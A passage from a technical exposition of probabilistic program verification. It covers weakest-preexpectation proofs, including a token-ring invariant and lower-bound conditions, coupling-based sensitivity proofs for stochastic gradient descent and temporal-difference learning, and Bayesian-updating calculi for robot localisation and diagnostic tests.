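Then wp(while B do C, f) ≤ I. The approximations begin at 0, which is below I. If one of them is below I, applying the right-hand side to it gives something no larger than the left-hand side of this inequality, so the next one is below I too. Their limit is therefore at most I. This rule, called Park induction, requires only one pass through the loop body.

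McIver and Morgan open their book with a program that turns a fair coin into a coin of any bias p. It sets x to p and tosses the coin. If it lands heads, the program doubles x, subtracts 1 if the result is above 1, and tosses again. If it lands tails, the program stops. They claim that x is then above 1/2 with probability exactly p.

The invariant is x. If x is at most 1/2, stopping yields 0 and continuing leads to 2x, so the average is ½ · 0 + ½ · 2x = x. If x is above 1/2, stopping yields 1 and continuing leads to 2x − 1, so the average is ½ · 1 + ½(2x − 1), which is again x. The condition holds with equality, so the probability is at most p. These two cases cover every p between 0 and 1, whereas a tool that lists states would have to treat one p at a time.

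### Why lower bounds are harder

Reversing the inequality does not guarantee that I is a lower bound. In the loop "while true do skip", every I satisfies the reversed inequality with equality, but the true value is 0 because the loop never ends. The same thing happened with the action "wait" in value iteration, where the upper sequence stayed at 1.

Termination with probability 1 does not solve the problem either. Hark and colleagues give a loop that tosses a fair coin on each pass, where one outcome ends the loop and the other adds 1 to b. A counter k records the number of passes. The expected final value of b is b + 1, but b + 1 + 2^k also satisfies the condition, because the extra 2^k doubles whenever the loop continues, which happens half the time. Starting from k = 0, this gives a lower bound of b + 2, which is higher than the true value. The excess comes from ever larger values in ever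 less likely runs.

They prove that a candidate satisfying the reversed inequality is a true lower bound if any one of the following also holds:

- For each starting state there is a fixed limit on the number of passes.
- The expected number of passes is finite, I equals f whenever the loop has ended, and the average change of I in one pass never exceeds some constant.
- Both f and I stay below a constant, and the loop ends with probability 1.

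The theorem also has small technical conditions, such as that the values involved are finite. It adapts the optional stopping theorem of probability theory, which describes when a gambler can't gain by choosing when to leave a fair game. In the example, the average change of the false bound grows with 2^k, so the second condition fails, and the first and third also fail. The biased-coin program meets the third condition because its x stays between 0 and 1 and it continues with probability only 1/2 after each toss. So p is a lower bound as well as an upper bound.

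### The ring for every N

Let three tokens stand on a ring of N processes, and let a, b and c be the gaps from the first token to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. One step of the protocol tosses coins u, v and w for the three tokens, where 1 means that the token moves. The program is a single loop:

1. while a, b and c are all positive, do lines 2 to 4
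2. set each of u, v and w to 0 or 1 by a fair coin
3. a := a + v − u; b := b + w − v; c := c + u − w
4. t := t + 1

The loop ends when a gap reaches 0, because two tokens have then met and vanished. The payoff is t, which starts at 0 and ends as the number of steps. The gaps always add up to N because the changes in line 3 cancel. McIver and Morgan show that one can first prove a true-or-false property like this with ordinary, non-probabilistic reasoning, then assume it in the probabilistic part of the proof.

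The invariant depends on the product abc. After one step the product is (a + v − u)(b + w − v)(c + u − w), and we need its average over the eight outcomes of the coins. Multiplying out gives four sorts of term:

- The product abc does not depend on the coins.
- Terms with one change, such as bc(v − u), average 0 because the coins are fair.
- Terms with two changes, such as c(v − u)(w − v), are non-zero only if u and w agree and v differs. This happens in two outcomes out of eight, and the product of the two changes is then −1, so the term averages −c/4. The other two terms average −a/4 and −b/4.
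- The product of all three changes is always 0, because at least two of the three coins must agree.

The average product after one step is therefore abc − (a + b + c)/4, or abc − N/4. Multiplying by 4/N, we find that 4abc/N falls by exactly 1 per step on average.

The ring of five can be used to check this. From gaps 1, 2, 2, with product 4, four outcomes keep the product at 4, two lead to gaps 1, 1, 3 with product 3, and two end the loop with product 0. The average product is therefore 22/8 = 2.75, which is 5/4 less than 4. From gaps 1, 1, 3, the average is (2 × 3 + 2 × 4)/8 = 1.75, which is 5/4 less than 3.

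The average of I = t + 4abc/N does not change from one pass to the next, because each pass raises t by 1 and lowers 4abc/N by 1 on average. When the loop ends, abc = 0, so I equals t. If t starts at 0, the induction rule then gives the initial value of 4abc/N as an upper bound on the expected final value of t.

For the lower bound, we use the second condition of Hark and colleagues, which requires the expected number of passes to be finite. The upper bound alone does not prove this, because wp assigns 0 to a run that never ends. Any gap is shorter than N and shrinks by 1 with probability 1/4 at each step, so from every state the loop has a probability of at least 1/4^N of ending within the next N steps. The expected number of passes is therefore finite. The average change of I in a pass is also bounded, because abc is bounded for a given N. So 4abc/N is the exact expected time for every odd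 N and every arrangement of three tokens.

For N = 5 it gives the same 3.2 and 2.4 as before. A product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so abc ≤ (N/3)³, and the expected time is at most 4N²/27. Unlike PRISM's results, this proof covers every ring size, but it covers only initial states with three tokens.

### The same number from both methods

The two families of methods compute the same thing. McIver and Morgan picture the execution of a pGCL program as a board game. Each square is a program state and has a pile of face-down cards. The player takes a card and rolls a die to choose among the squares listed on it. If the pile is empty, the game ends and the player keeps the money on the square. The board is an MDP in which drawing a card is choosing an action, rolling the die is the random transition, and the money is the payoff f.

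For loops without free choice, the MDP is a Markov chain, and Hark and colleagues prove that the loop's weakest preexpectation equals the expected value of f in the state where the chain stops, with 0 for runs that never stop. For programs with free choices, wp is the smallest expected reward that any policy can obtain in the MDP, though some researchers use the largest instead. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest and proves its calculus correct against MDPs that may have infinitely many states.

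The earlier system with actions A and B can be written as a loop whose body is the free choice A ⊓ B. The loop's wp for the payoff [goal] is the least solution of X = min(0.8, 0.45 + 0.5X). Iterating this equation from 0 gives exactly the numbers that value iteration produced for the minimum, ending at 0.8.

Fixing a policy refines a program by removing its free choices. A lower bound proved with those choices left open therefore holds for every policy, including one learned by a neural network, without any analysis of the network. But the bound can be no better than the worst policy allows. If some available action drives the robot off a cliff, a proof about all policies is useless, and a useful one has to take the trained policy into account.

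### What the calculus cannot do by itself

The proof for the ring is a few lines of algebra, but nothing in the rules suggests looking at abc. Checking an invariant is mechanical once someone has found it, though finding it can be a research problem. Model checking doesn't require an invariant, so PRISM can compute its results from the protocol alone.

No general test can decide whether a probabilistic program terminates with probability 1. An ordinary program is a probabilistic program that tosses no coins, so such a test would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Checking a proposed upper bound on a wp is also undecidable for arbitrary programs. However, *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tool can detect a false upper bound by computing the approximations from 0,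 which exceed the bound after finitely many rounds. If the bound is true, the tool may run for ever without confirming it.

One example is a loop that tosses a fair coin and stops on heads, where each tail costs 1. The expected cost is 1, and the approximations 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keep increasing without exceeding that bound. Induction with I = 1 in every state fails at first. One pass gives ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 + 1) = 1.5, which exceeds 1, because I assigns a cost of 1 even after the loop has ended.

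A stronger version of the rule, k-induction, repairs this automatically by taking the smaller of the old I and the result of one pass. The new function is 1 while the loop is running and 0 once it has ended. A second pass gives ½ · 0 + ½ · (1 + 1) = 1, which no longer exceeds the bound, so the proof succeeds. The rule can prove more with larger values of k, but some true bounds can't be proved with any k.

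### How far automation has come

Basgöze and colleagues count Caesar among the best automated verifiers for this calculus. To check whether one expectation is at most another, Caesar encodes a violation of the inequality as a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If no such values exist, the bound holds.

The main obstacle to larger programs is the size of the expectations. For example, a program might go through an array of N numbers and, for each positive one, toss a coin to decide whether to set x to 0. The expected final value of x is its initial value halved once for each positive entry. Existing tools write this as 2^N cases, one for every combination of positive and non-positive entries, even though only the number of positive entries matters.

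Basgöze and colleagues use this in a tool called DDSolve. It stores expectations in decision diagrams similar to PRISM's, except that the branches test formulas such as A[0] > 0 instead of single bits, so the variables can range over infinitely many values. For the array program, the diagram grows only with the square of N. An SMT solver also removes branches that no state can reach. In another example with 40 loop iterations, this pruning cut the diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

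With these changes, they extended the verification of a distributed protocol from 5 participants to 25, and that of array programs from 5 entries to hundreds. The difference is smaller on Caesar's own benchmarks. Caesar solved most of the original ones in under a tenth of a second, less time than DDSolve takes to start. Of the eight harder ones, DDSolve did better on four and Caesar on two. DDSolve also beat the model checker Storm on two of three families of finite models, given enough processor threads.

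Most of DDSolve's benchmarks have expectations that are linear apart from case distinctions. Pruning often takes too much computation when variables are multiplied together, as they are in the ring's invariant, which is a product of three variables. For proofs by induction, the user has to rewrite nested loops as a single loop by hand. A neural network would also be a difficult input, because a common type of network, written as a program, has a conditional for each unit, and each conditional can double the number of cases.

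Software can also search for the invariant. Basgöze and colleagues cite several such methods, including one by Bao, Trivedi and colleagues that learns candidate invariants from data. The induction rule still has to confirm each candidate, so a bad one wastes time but cannot lead to a false bound.

Verscht and colleagues extended the calculus to handle several payoffs at once. In their example, a robot travels along a line to a goal. A fast move covers two positions and causes a breakdown with probability 0.3, while a slow move covers one position and causes a breakdown with probability 0.05. Each move takes one unit of time. The robot should reach the goal with high probability and have time left over, but no single policy is best at both.

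With the goal five positions away and five units of time, the safest policy makes three slow moves and then one fast move. It succeeds with probability 0.86 and leaves 1.3 units of time on average. Always moving fast leaves 2.8 units but succeeds with probability only 0.49. The calculus yields every combination of success probability and average time left that some policy can achieve. To achieve a combination in between, such as a probability of 0.74 with 2.1 units left, the robot tosses a biased coin at the start to choose one of two policies. Verscht and colleagues construct the policies by refining the original program, filling in its free choices.

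The safest policy ends with a risky move because the robot advances before the program draws the breakdown, and the payoff depends only on whether the robot has reached the goal. A breakdown on arrival therefore still counts as success. If the payoff also required a working robot, the best policy would be to move slowly all the way, with a success probability of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The calculus is correct in both cases, but the best policy depends on the payoff specified, as it did for the vacuum cleaner that kept emptying its dirt container.

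The work also suggests that such proofs may come to take less effort to write. Verscht and colleagues checked all their theorems in the proof assistant Lean, with a large language model helping to write the formal proofs. They report that the process exposed subtle edge cases.

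## Gradient descent and temporal-difference learning: comparing two runs

The proof for the ring followed a single run of a single program, but many questions about learning algorithms compare two runs. For example, we may ask how much the trained weights would change if one training example were different, or whether a reinforcement learner's initial guesses matter. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) adapts the calculus to such questions and applies it to stochastic gradient descent and to temporal-difference learning, a basic method of reinforcement learning.

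### Sensitivity and couplings

A program's sensitivity is how much its output can change when its input changes. A program is k-sensitive if its outputs are never more than k times as far apart as its inputs. A randomised program has many possible outputs for each input, so measuring its sensitivity requires a distance between probability distributions.

Suppose two coins land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.6. If we toss them independently, they disagree half the time, but so do two identical fair coins, so this is a poor measure of how different they are. A coupling makes both results depend on the same randomness. For example, we can draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the first coin land heads if u is below 0.5 and the second if u is below 0.6. Each coin keeps its own probability of heads, but they now disagree only when u falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which has probability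 0.1.

The Kantorovich distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over all couplings of them. For the coins, it is 0.1 if a disagreement counts as a distance of 1. The average outputs of two runs can't differ by more than the Kantorovich distance, and any coupling gives an upper bound on that distance. The shared randomness exists only in the proof, so nobody has to run the program twice.

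A bad coupling can make the bound useless. Aguirre and colleagues also analysed a card shuffle that repeatedly moves a randomly chosen card to the top. Suppose two decks start in different orders. If both runs always pick the same position, the decks never match. If they instead pick the same card, wherever it lies in each deck, it ends up on top of both. The block of matching cards at the top grows whenever the runs pick a card outside it. For 52 cards, their bound implies that after 441 moves the starting order changes the probability of any event by less than 0.01.

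### Rules for pairs of states

In this calculus, a relational expectation assigns a non-negative number, or infinity, to each pair of states, one from each run. A typical example is the distance between the two runs' weights. The relational preexpectation of a program is computed backwards from the end of the program, as wp is. For each pair of starting states, it gives an upper bound on the average final value of the relational expectation under some coupling of the two runs.

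The rules for assignments and sequences work as before, except that each assignment now changes both states. The rule for conditionals returns infinity unless both runs take the same branch. The loop rule again uses an invariant, whose average must not rise when both runs make one pass through the loop together.

The rule for random sampling minimizes, over all couplings of the two draws, the average value afterwards. Finding the minimum can be hard, but any coupling gives a valid upper bound. If both runs draw uniformly from n items, one can pair the items using a one-to-one map and average over the n pairs.

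This gives an upper bound rather than the exact distance because the exact distance does not compose. Suppose a program tosses one fair coin for x and another for y, and its input determines which comes first. Run 1 tosses for x first and run 2 for y first. Both end with two independent fair bits, so the distance between the two distributions is 0. A step-by-step proof has to couple x in run 1 with y in run 2, then y in run 1 with x in run 2. The runs end in the same state only if each second toss matches the other run's first toss, which has probability at most 1/2, so the best bound from this approach is 1/2.

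Real proofs can lose precision as well. For a shuffle of N cards that swaps two random cards at a time, Aguirre and colleagues proved a bound proportional to N² log N swaps, but Aldous had already shown with a global argument that a multiple of N² is enough.

Applying the ordinary wp instead to a program followed by a copy of itself would require a much more complicated invariant to prove that the two distributions are similar, because the two copies would draw independently. Two copies of gradient descent would pick different examples at almost every step, so their weights would differ even if the training sets were identical.

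### Gradient descent with one example changed

Stochastic gradient descent is a short program. Here S is the training set, w the weights, T the number of steps and αₜ the size of step t:

1. w := w₀; t := 0
2. while t < T do lines 3 to 5
3. draw an example s uniformly from S
4. w := w − αₜ · (gradient of the loss on s at w)
5. t := t + 1

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved with pen and paper that this algorithm is stable, meaning that no single training example has much influence on the result. Aguirre and colleagues derived the same bound in their calculus. Both proofs make three assumptions:

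- The loss on each example is convex in the weights, so its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points.
- The gradient is never longer than L. Moving the weights by a distance d therefore changes the loss by at most Ld.
- The gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two sets of weights, and no step is larger than 2/β.

Let S₁ and S₂ be two training sets of n examples that differ in exactly one. The coupling draws the same index for both runs, so they use the same example with probability 1 − 1/n and different examples with probability 1/n. Let d be the distance between the two runs' weights before the draw.

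If both runs use the same example, d does not grow. With a single weight and the loss β(w − z)²/2, for instance, the gradient is β(w − z), and the step multiplies their difference in weight by 1 − αβ. That factor lies between −1 and 1 as long as α is at most 2/β. Hardt and colleagues prove the general case from convexity.

If the examples differ, the two gradients may point in opposite directions. Each run moves by at most αL, so the new distance is at most d + 2αL. The average over both cases is at most d + 2αL/n.

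As the loop invariant, Aguirre and colleagues take the current distance plus 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes still to come. (If the runs have made different numbers of steps, the invariant is infinite, but this never happens.) Each pass adds at most 2αL/n to the distance on average and removes exactly that amount from the remaining sum. On the ring, t and 4abc/N balanced each other in the same way. Both runs start from the same weights, so at the start the distance is 0 and the invariant equals

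(2L/n) · (α₀ + α₁ + … + α₍T−1₎).

This is the bound on the expected distance between the final weights. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the step sizes add up to 100 and the bound is 0.02. The expected loss on any given example then differs by at most L times that bound, or 0.02.

With a constant step size, the bound depends on the number of passes through the data, not on the amount of data. In this example, each pass adds 0.02 to the bound, so after 50 passes it is 1, which is useless if typical losses are below 1. More data helps if the steps also get smaller. With a million examples and steps of 0.001, the bound after one pass is 0.002.

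The 2019 paper assumes that the loss is convex and stays between 0 and 1 for all possible weights. Only a constant function can satisfy both assumptions, because a convex function that rises anywhere keeps rising at least as fast in that direction. The proof doesn't use the upper limit, so removing it repairs the theorem.

### From stability to generalisation

An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if changing one training example never changes the expected loss on any example by more than ε. Hardt and colleagues show that the average training loss and the expected loss on new data then differ by at most ε in expectation.

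Suppose we train a model on a set that contains z, then replace z with a fresh example z′ from the same distribution and train again. The second model's loss on z′ has the same distribution as the first model's loss on z, because in both cases we test a model on an example it was trained on. But the first model was not trained on z′, and by stability its expected loss on z′ is within ε of the second model's. So the expected losses on training examples and new examples differ by at most ε. In the example with ε = 0.02, an average training loss of 0.10 would imply an expected loss on new data of at most 0.12.

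The number of weights does not appear in the bound, so it can apply to a very large model. The bound also allows several passes through the data, whereas Hardt and colleagues note that earlier generalisation bounds for this method held for only one. However, it holds on average over possible training sets and does not guarantee a result for the particular set used. It also requires new data to come from the same distribution as the training data. A stable algorithm can still produce a poor model, since one that ignores its data and always returns w₀ is perfectly stable.

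### Without convexity

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so even a shared example can push two runs apart, just as two balls on either side of a ridge roll downhill into different valleys. Hardt and colleagues show that a step on a shared example multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 + αβ.

This makes the bound for constant step sizes useless. With β = 1 and the same figures as before, 10,000 steps can multiply an early difference by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The bound on the expected distance becomes roughly 3 × 10³⁹ instead of 0.02. The distance need not grow this much in real networks, but the assumptions no longer rule it out.

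Hardt and colleagues recover part of the result by noting that the two runs are identical until they first draw the example that differs. With 10,000 examples, the probability of drawing it within the first 1,000 steps is at most 10%. If the step sizes shrink during training, they are already small by the time the runs separate. With β = 1 and steps of 0.5/t, for example, shared examples can multiply a difference that exists after 1,000 steps by at most about 3.2 over the next 9,000. This gives a useful bound for non-convex losses if the steps are small enough and the number of steps grows no faster than nᶜ, for some c slightly above 1. The bound does not cover networks trained with larger steps or for much longer.

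The calculus itself does not require convexity. In an appendix, Aguirre and colleagues drop that assumption for projected gradient descent, which makes no random draws and moves the weights back into a permitted region after every step. They compare two loss functions whose gradients differ by at most g. With steps of α/t, the final weights differ by at most αg · T^(αβ+1). For α = 0.1, β = 1 and T = 10,000, this bound is about 2,500g. It is this large mostly because the last line of the derivation replaces a sum of at most 11 with T. Keeping the sum would give a bound of less than 3g.

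Strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, are at the other extreme. If the steps are small enough, each update on a shared example brings the two runs' parameters closer together, and the algorithm remains stable however long it trains.

### Forgetting the starting values

Temporal-difference learning estimates how much reward an agent will collect in the long run if it follows a given policy. The value of a state is the expected sum of all future rewards, where a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its size. The discount factor γ is below 1. In the simplest version, tabular TD(0), the program keeps a table V with one estimate per state and improves it in N sweeps:

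1. n := 0; while n < N do lines 2 to 5
2. for each state i, do lines 3 and 4
3. draw an action from the policy in state i, then a reward r and a next state j from the environment
4. W[i] := (1 − α) · V[i] + α · (r + γ · V[j])
5. V := W; n := n + 1

Line 4 mixes the old estimate with a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the new estimate.

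The program starts with a table, usually a guess. Aguirre and colleagues, following an analysis by Amortila and others, ask how long the guess affects the result. They compare two runs with different starting tables and let D be the largest difference between corresponding entries. Both runs use the same policy in the same environment, so the coupling can give them the same action, reward and next state.

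The calculus works backwards, so it reaches the draw of the next state before the draw of the action. At that point the proof can't yet assume that the two runs chose the same action. It therefore couples the next states so that they are the same if the actions agree and drawn independently if they don't. It couples the rewards in the same way. The coupling for the action then makes the actions agree, so the case with independent draws never occurs.

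When we subtract one run's line 4 from the other's, the reward cancels. What remains is

(1 − α)(V₁[i] − V₂[i]) + αγ(V₁[j] − V₂[j]).

Both differences in brackets are at most D, so the new entries differ by at most (1 − α + αγ)D. An invariant for the inner loop extends this bound to the whole table. An invariant for the outer loop shows that each sweep multiplies the bound by the same factor, so after N sweeps the expected largest difference is at most (1 − α + αγ)ᴺ · D.

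For α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.95. If one table starts with 0 everywhere and the other with 10, the difference after one sweep is 9.5. After 100 sweeps it is about 0.06, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. Convergence is much slower for an agent that looks further ahead and learns in smaller steps. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.999, and the same reduction takes about 5,100 sweeps.

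This proves that the effect of the starting values disappears, but not that the algorithm converges to the true values. Suppose there is only one state and every reward is 1. With γ = 0.9, the true value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A program with a bug that counts every reward twice would converge to 20, and the proof would apply to it unchanged, because the reward cancels when the two runs are compared.

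Even without a bug, the estimates may not settle. If the reward in this example is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average estimate approaches 10. But every new reward moves the estimate again, and with α = 0.5 its standard deviation stays near 1.6 however long the program runs. The distribution of the estimates still converges. Researchers have used proof assistants to prove a different theorem for related algorithms, that the estimates themselves converge to the true values.

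The proof holds for any finite number of states, but it depends on storing the values in a table, so that line 4 changes one entry and leaves the rest alone. If a neural network computes all the values, adjusting it for one state also changes its output for others, and the inequality no longer follows. The proof also assumes a fixed policy, so it covers evaluating a policy but not learning one.

### How much work the proofs take

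An earlier logic, EpRHL, handled gradient descent. Barthe, Espitau and colleagues presented it in *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (2017). Each EpRHL statement relates two programs through a condition and a distance for the states before the runs, a condition and a distance for the states after them, and a function f(z) = az + b. If the distance before is z, some coupling keeps the expected distance after at or below f(z). To bound two programs run in sequence, one applies their functions in turn. EpRHL extends pRHL, an older logic that couples random draws through one-to-one maps, as *Relational reasoning via probabilistic coupling* (2015) describes.

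Gradient descent fits this format awkwardly. A shared example gives the function z and the differing one gives z + 2αL, so the proof has to split into two cases and combine them according to their probabilities. EpRHL needs a special, rather complex rule for this. In the newer calculus, the sampling rule already averages over all n pairs of examples, so the two cases are just different terms in the sum. Aguirre and colleagues call their proof much simpler, and it takes only a page or two. They also derive the core rules of EpRHL in their calculus.

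The older proofs have one advantage, which is that Barthe and colleagues implemented their logic in the proof assistant EasyCrypt and used it to check their main examples, while the newer paper gives its derivations for human readers. The gap between algorithm and code remains, since the gradient descent in the 2019 paper uses exact real numbers and takes the gradient as given. The calculus is also proved sound only for discrete random draws, such as picking a training example, so the soundness proof doesn't cover adding Gaussian noise to the gradient.

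The requirement that both runs take the same branches is more restrictive in practice. Many training programs stop when the error on held-out data stops improving. Changing one training example might change the stopping time, and the basic loop rule would then return infinity. Aguirre and colleagues offer additional rules that let one run continue while the other pauses. They demonstrate these rules on a program that counts heads in N tosses of a coin. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.3, the expected counts for runs of 100 and 110 tosses differ by at most 3. They say the additional rules are not sufficient for arbitrary programs.

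*Bluebell* (2024) presents a logic that combines couplings with reasoning about independence, and *Complete Quantum Relational Hoare Logics from Optimal Transport Duality* (2025) uses couplings for quantum programs. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends the mathematics of stability to a common variant of gradient descent in which each step carries over part of the previous one. Formal tools cannot yet follow such work routinely. Hsu, a co-author of both the logic and the calculus, wrote on the SIGPLAN blog in 2020 that many randomised algorithms from undergraduate courses were still hard for these tools to handle.

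## Bayesian updating: a robot's location and a classifier

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every possibility and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in, whereas gradient descent and temporal-difference learning each keep a single current estimate. The learner starts from a prior, the probabilities before the evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true. It then normalises the products, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior.

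The language pGCL has random choice but no statement for learning from evidence. Ye, Woodcock and Foster (2023), in *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty*, built on Hehner's earlier work to create a calculus with such a statement. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which evidence can reduce.

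### Conditioning on evidence

In the Monty Hall game, a contestant who switches wins with probability 2/3. Suppose instead that the host has forgotten where the prize is, opens one of the other two curtains at random, and happens not to reveal it. The contestant's first pick was right with probability 1/3, in which case the host could not have revealed the prize. The first pick was wrong with probability 2/3, and the host would then have revealed the prize half the time, so the probability of a wrong pick and no reveal is 1/3. These two cases are equally likely, so switching now wins with probability 1/2, as Ye and colleagues prove. The contestant sees the same thing in both games, but the correct update depends on how the host chose the curtain.

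A program conditions on an observation with a command, usually called observe, that discards every run in which the observation is false. With the forgetful host, the remaining runs have a total probability of 2/3, and switching wins in half of them.

The result also depends on where in the program the division takes place. Suppose a program draws x uniformly between 0 and 1. If x is above 1/2, it draws a second number y the same way and conditions on y being above 1/2. If the program discards the runs that fail this condition and normalises once at the end, it loses half the runs with x above 1/2 and none of the others, so the probability that x is above 1/2 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Sato, Aguirre and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs*, normalise at each conditioning step instead, which leaves the probability at 1/2. With this convention, they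 can prove that deleting the branch does not change the distribution of x, and such deletions make inference faster. Both conventions are consistent, but a programmer who assumes the wrong one will misinterpret a correct proof.

### Locating a robot

Ye and colleagues treat a program as a function that gives, for each initial state and each final state, the probability that the program ends in that final state if it starts in that initial state. To run two programs in sequence, they multiply the programs' probabilities and sum over all the intermediate states. To learn from evidence, they multiply the program's probabilities by a likelihood function and normalise, an operation written ‖. The likelihoods don't have to be probabilities, because normalisation cancels any common factor.

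The main example is a robot in a circular room with three cells. Cells 0 and 2 have doors, and cell 1 has a blank wall. The robot has a map but no information about its location, so the prior is 1/3 for each cell. Its sensor reports "door" or "wall" and is four times as likely to be right as wrong. The likelihood function for a "door" reading is therefore 4 at cells 0 and 2, and 1 at cell 1.

After one such reading, the products are 4/3, 1/3 and 4/3. They add up to 3, so the posterior is 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. The robot then moves one cell to the right, and from cell 2 this takes it back to cell 0. The full program alternates readings and moves:

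((((prior ‖ door); move) ‖ door); move) ‖ wall

| Step | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sensor reads "door" | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Robot moves right | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Sensor reads "door" | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Robot moves right | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Sensor reads "wall" | 1/18 | 8/9 | 1/18 |

Ye and colleagues prove each posterior in the table as a theorem. The final posterior, 8/9, is easy to check. If the robot started at cell 2, all three readings were right, and it is now at cell 1. If it started at cell 0 or cell 1, only one reading was right. When a correct reading is w times as likely as a wrong one, starting cells 2, 0 and 1 have weights w³, w and w, so the probability that the robot is now at cell 1 is w²/(w² + 2). For w = 4, this is 16/18, or 8/9.

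The same formula shows how much the answer depends on the sensor model. If the real sensor is right only 60% of the time, w is 1.5 and the robot should give cell 1 a probability of 53%, not 89%. The theorem stays true, because the factor of 4 is part of the program. The program also assumes that every move succeeds. If the wheels slip in one move out of ten and leave the robot where it was, the probability should be 85%. The programmer could account for this by adding one more random choice to the program, but only if they know about the slipping.

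The calculus also has general laws. Under mild conditions, the order of the robot's readings makes no difference while it stands still. The order of readings and moves does matter: from the uniform prior, a "door" reading followed by a move gives probabilities of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, but a move followed by the reading gives 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9.

Ye and colleagues argue that the observe statement cannot express this sensor because it accepts only true-or-false conditions. This seems too strong, because a program can first draw the reading at random, correct with probability 0.8, and then observe that it was "door". The likelihood ratio is still four to one, so the posterior is the same. In this example, writing the likelihood directly is more convenient but not more powerful.

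### A classifier with three parameters

The paper's example of classification in machine learning is a COVID-19 test, which sorts people into infected and not infected. It has three parameters. Before the test, the person is infected with probability p₁. The test is positive with probability p₂ if the person is infected and with probability p₃ if not. Ye and colleagues prove that after one positive result the probability of infection is

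p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)p₃).

After a second positive result, p₂² and p₃² replace p₂ and p₃. With p₁ = 0.002, p₂ = 0.89 and p₃ = 0.05, the probability of infection is 3.4% after one positive test and 38.8% after two. The first figure is low because most people are not infected. Out of 100,000 people, the test flags 178 of the 200 who are infected, but also 4,990 of the 99,800 who are not.

The result holds for all values of the parameters, but it is Bayes' theorem applied to two cases. It involves no training, data set or network, and the three numbers are given. Engineers could use a trained classifier's measured error rates as p₂ and p₃, but the proof would not show whether those rates still hold in use.

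The second result also assumes that the two tests err independently, which is easy to miss in the program. A false positive may have a lasting cause, such as a reaction to another substance in the person's body. If the second test always repeated the first one's result, the probability would stay at 3.4%. The prior matters just as much. If someone has a 10% chance of infection before the test, a single positive result raises it to 66%.

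### How much proof the examples needed

Ye and colleagues formalised their definitions and theorems in Isabelle/UTP, an extension of the proof assistant Isabelle, and say the reasoning is mostly automated. This is plausible for the robot and test programs because they have no loops and their proofs need only substitution, finite sums and arithmetic.

Loops took more work. To find the exact distribution that a loop produces, one proposes a candidate and proves both that it satisfies the loop's equation and that the probability of still being in the loop after n passes tends to 0. A theorem guarantees that the candidate is the only solution, provided each pass can lead to only finitely many states. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, Ye and colleagues proved that the average number of tosses until the first head is 1/p. The proof required rewriting an infinite sum, showing that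 it converges and solving an equation for its value.

The formalisation also uncovered an error in one of Hehner's published proofs. His program throws two dice until they match. In the formula for the final distribution, the probability of a particular double on a given throw should be 1/36, but Hehner had 1/6. With his value, the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 6 rather than 1.

The calculus has no free choice, so unlike wp, it cannot prove a bound for every policy at once. It also covers only discrete distributions, which rules out the normal distribution engineers often use for sensor noise.

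### Learning a mean

Sato and colleagues handle continuous distributions in the PPV framework. Its programs can also take other programs as inputs, as in probabilistic languages such as Church and Anglican. Aumann showed in 1961 that the standard spaces of probability theory do not generally support this combination, so PPV relies on a newer kind of space from 2017. Its users still work with familiar rules about averages and variances. One of its logics proves properties of a single program, and another compares two programs.

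One of their examples learns the mean of a normal distribution. Suppose a robot measures its distance to a wall, and the readings vary around the true distance with a known variance σ². The prior for the distance is also normal, with mean δ and variance ξ². Sato and colleagues prove that after n readings with sum T, the posterior is normal with

mean (Tξ² + δσ²)/(nξ² + σ²) and variance ξ²σ²/(nξ² + σ²).

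If the prior and the sensor noise both have a standard deviation of 2 cm, the prior counts as one extra reading. With a prior mean of 100 cm and readings of 103 and 106 cm, the posterior mean is 103 cm.

They also compare two runs with different priors but the same data. With prior means of 100 and 110 cm, the posterior means differ by 10/(n + 1) cm after n readings, or 0.1 cm when n = 99. PPV's theorem uses a stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions and equals 12.5/(n + 1) in this example. The theorem is meant to establish that enough data makes the divergence as small as one likes, as long as the average reading stays within a fixed limit.

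As printed, however, the theorem has its quantifiers in the wrong order, so the required number of readings, N, can depend on the readings themselves. If N is set to the length of the list, the condition "more than N readings" is never met, and the statement holds for any program. The intended theorem fixes N before the data arrive, and it does follow from the formula for the posterior. A proof assistant would have accepted the printed version too, since it is true, so a person still has to check that a theorem states what was intended.

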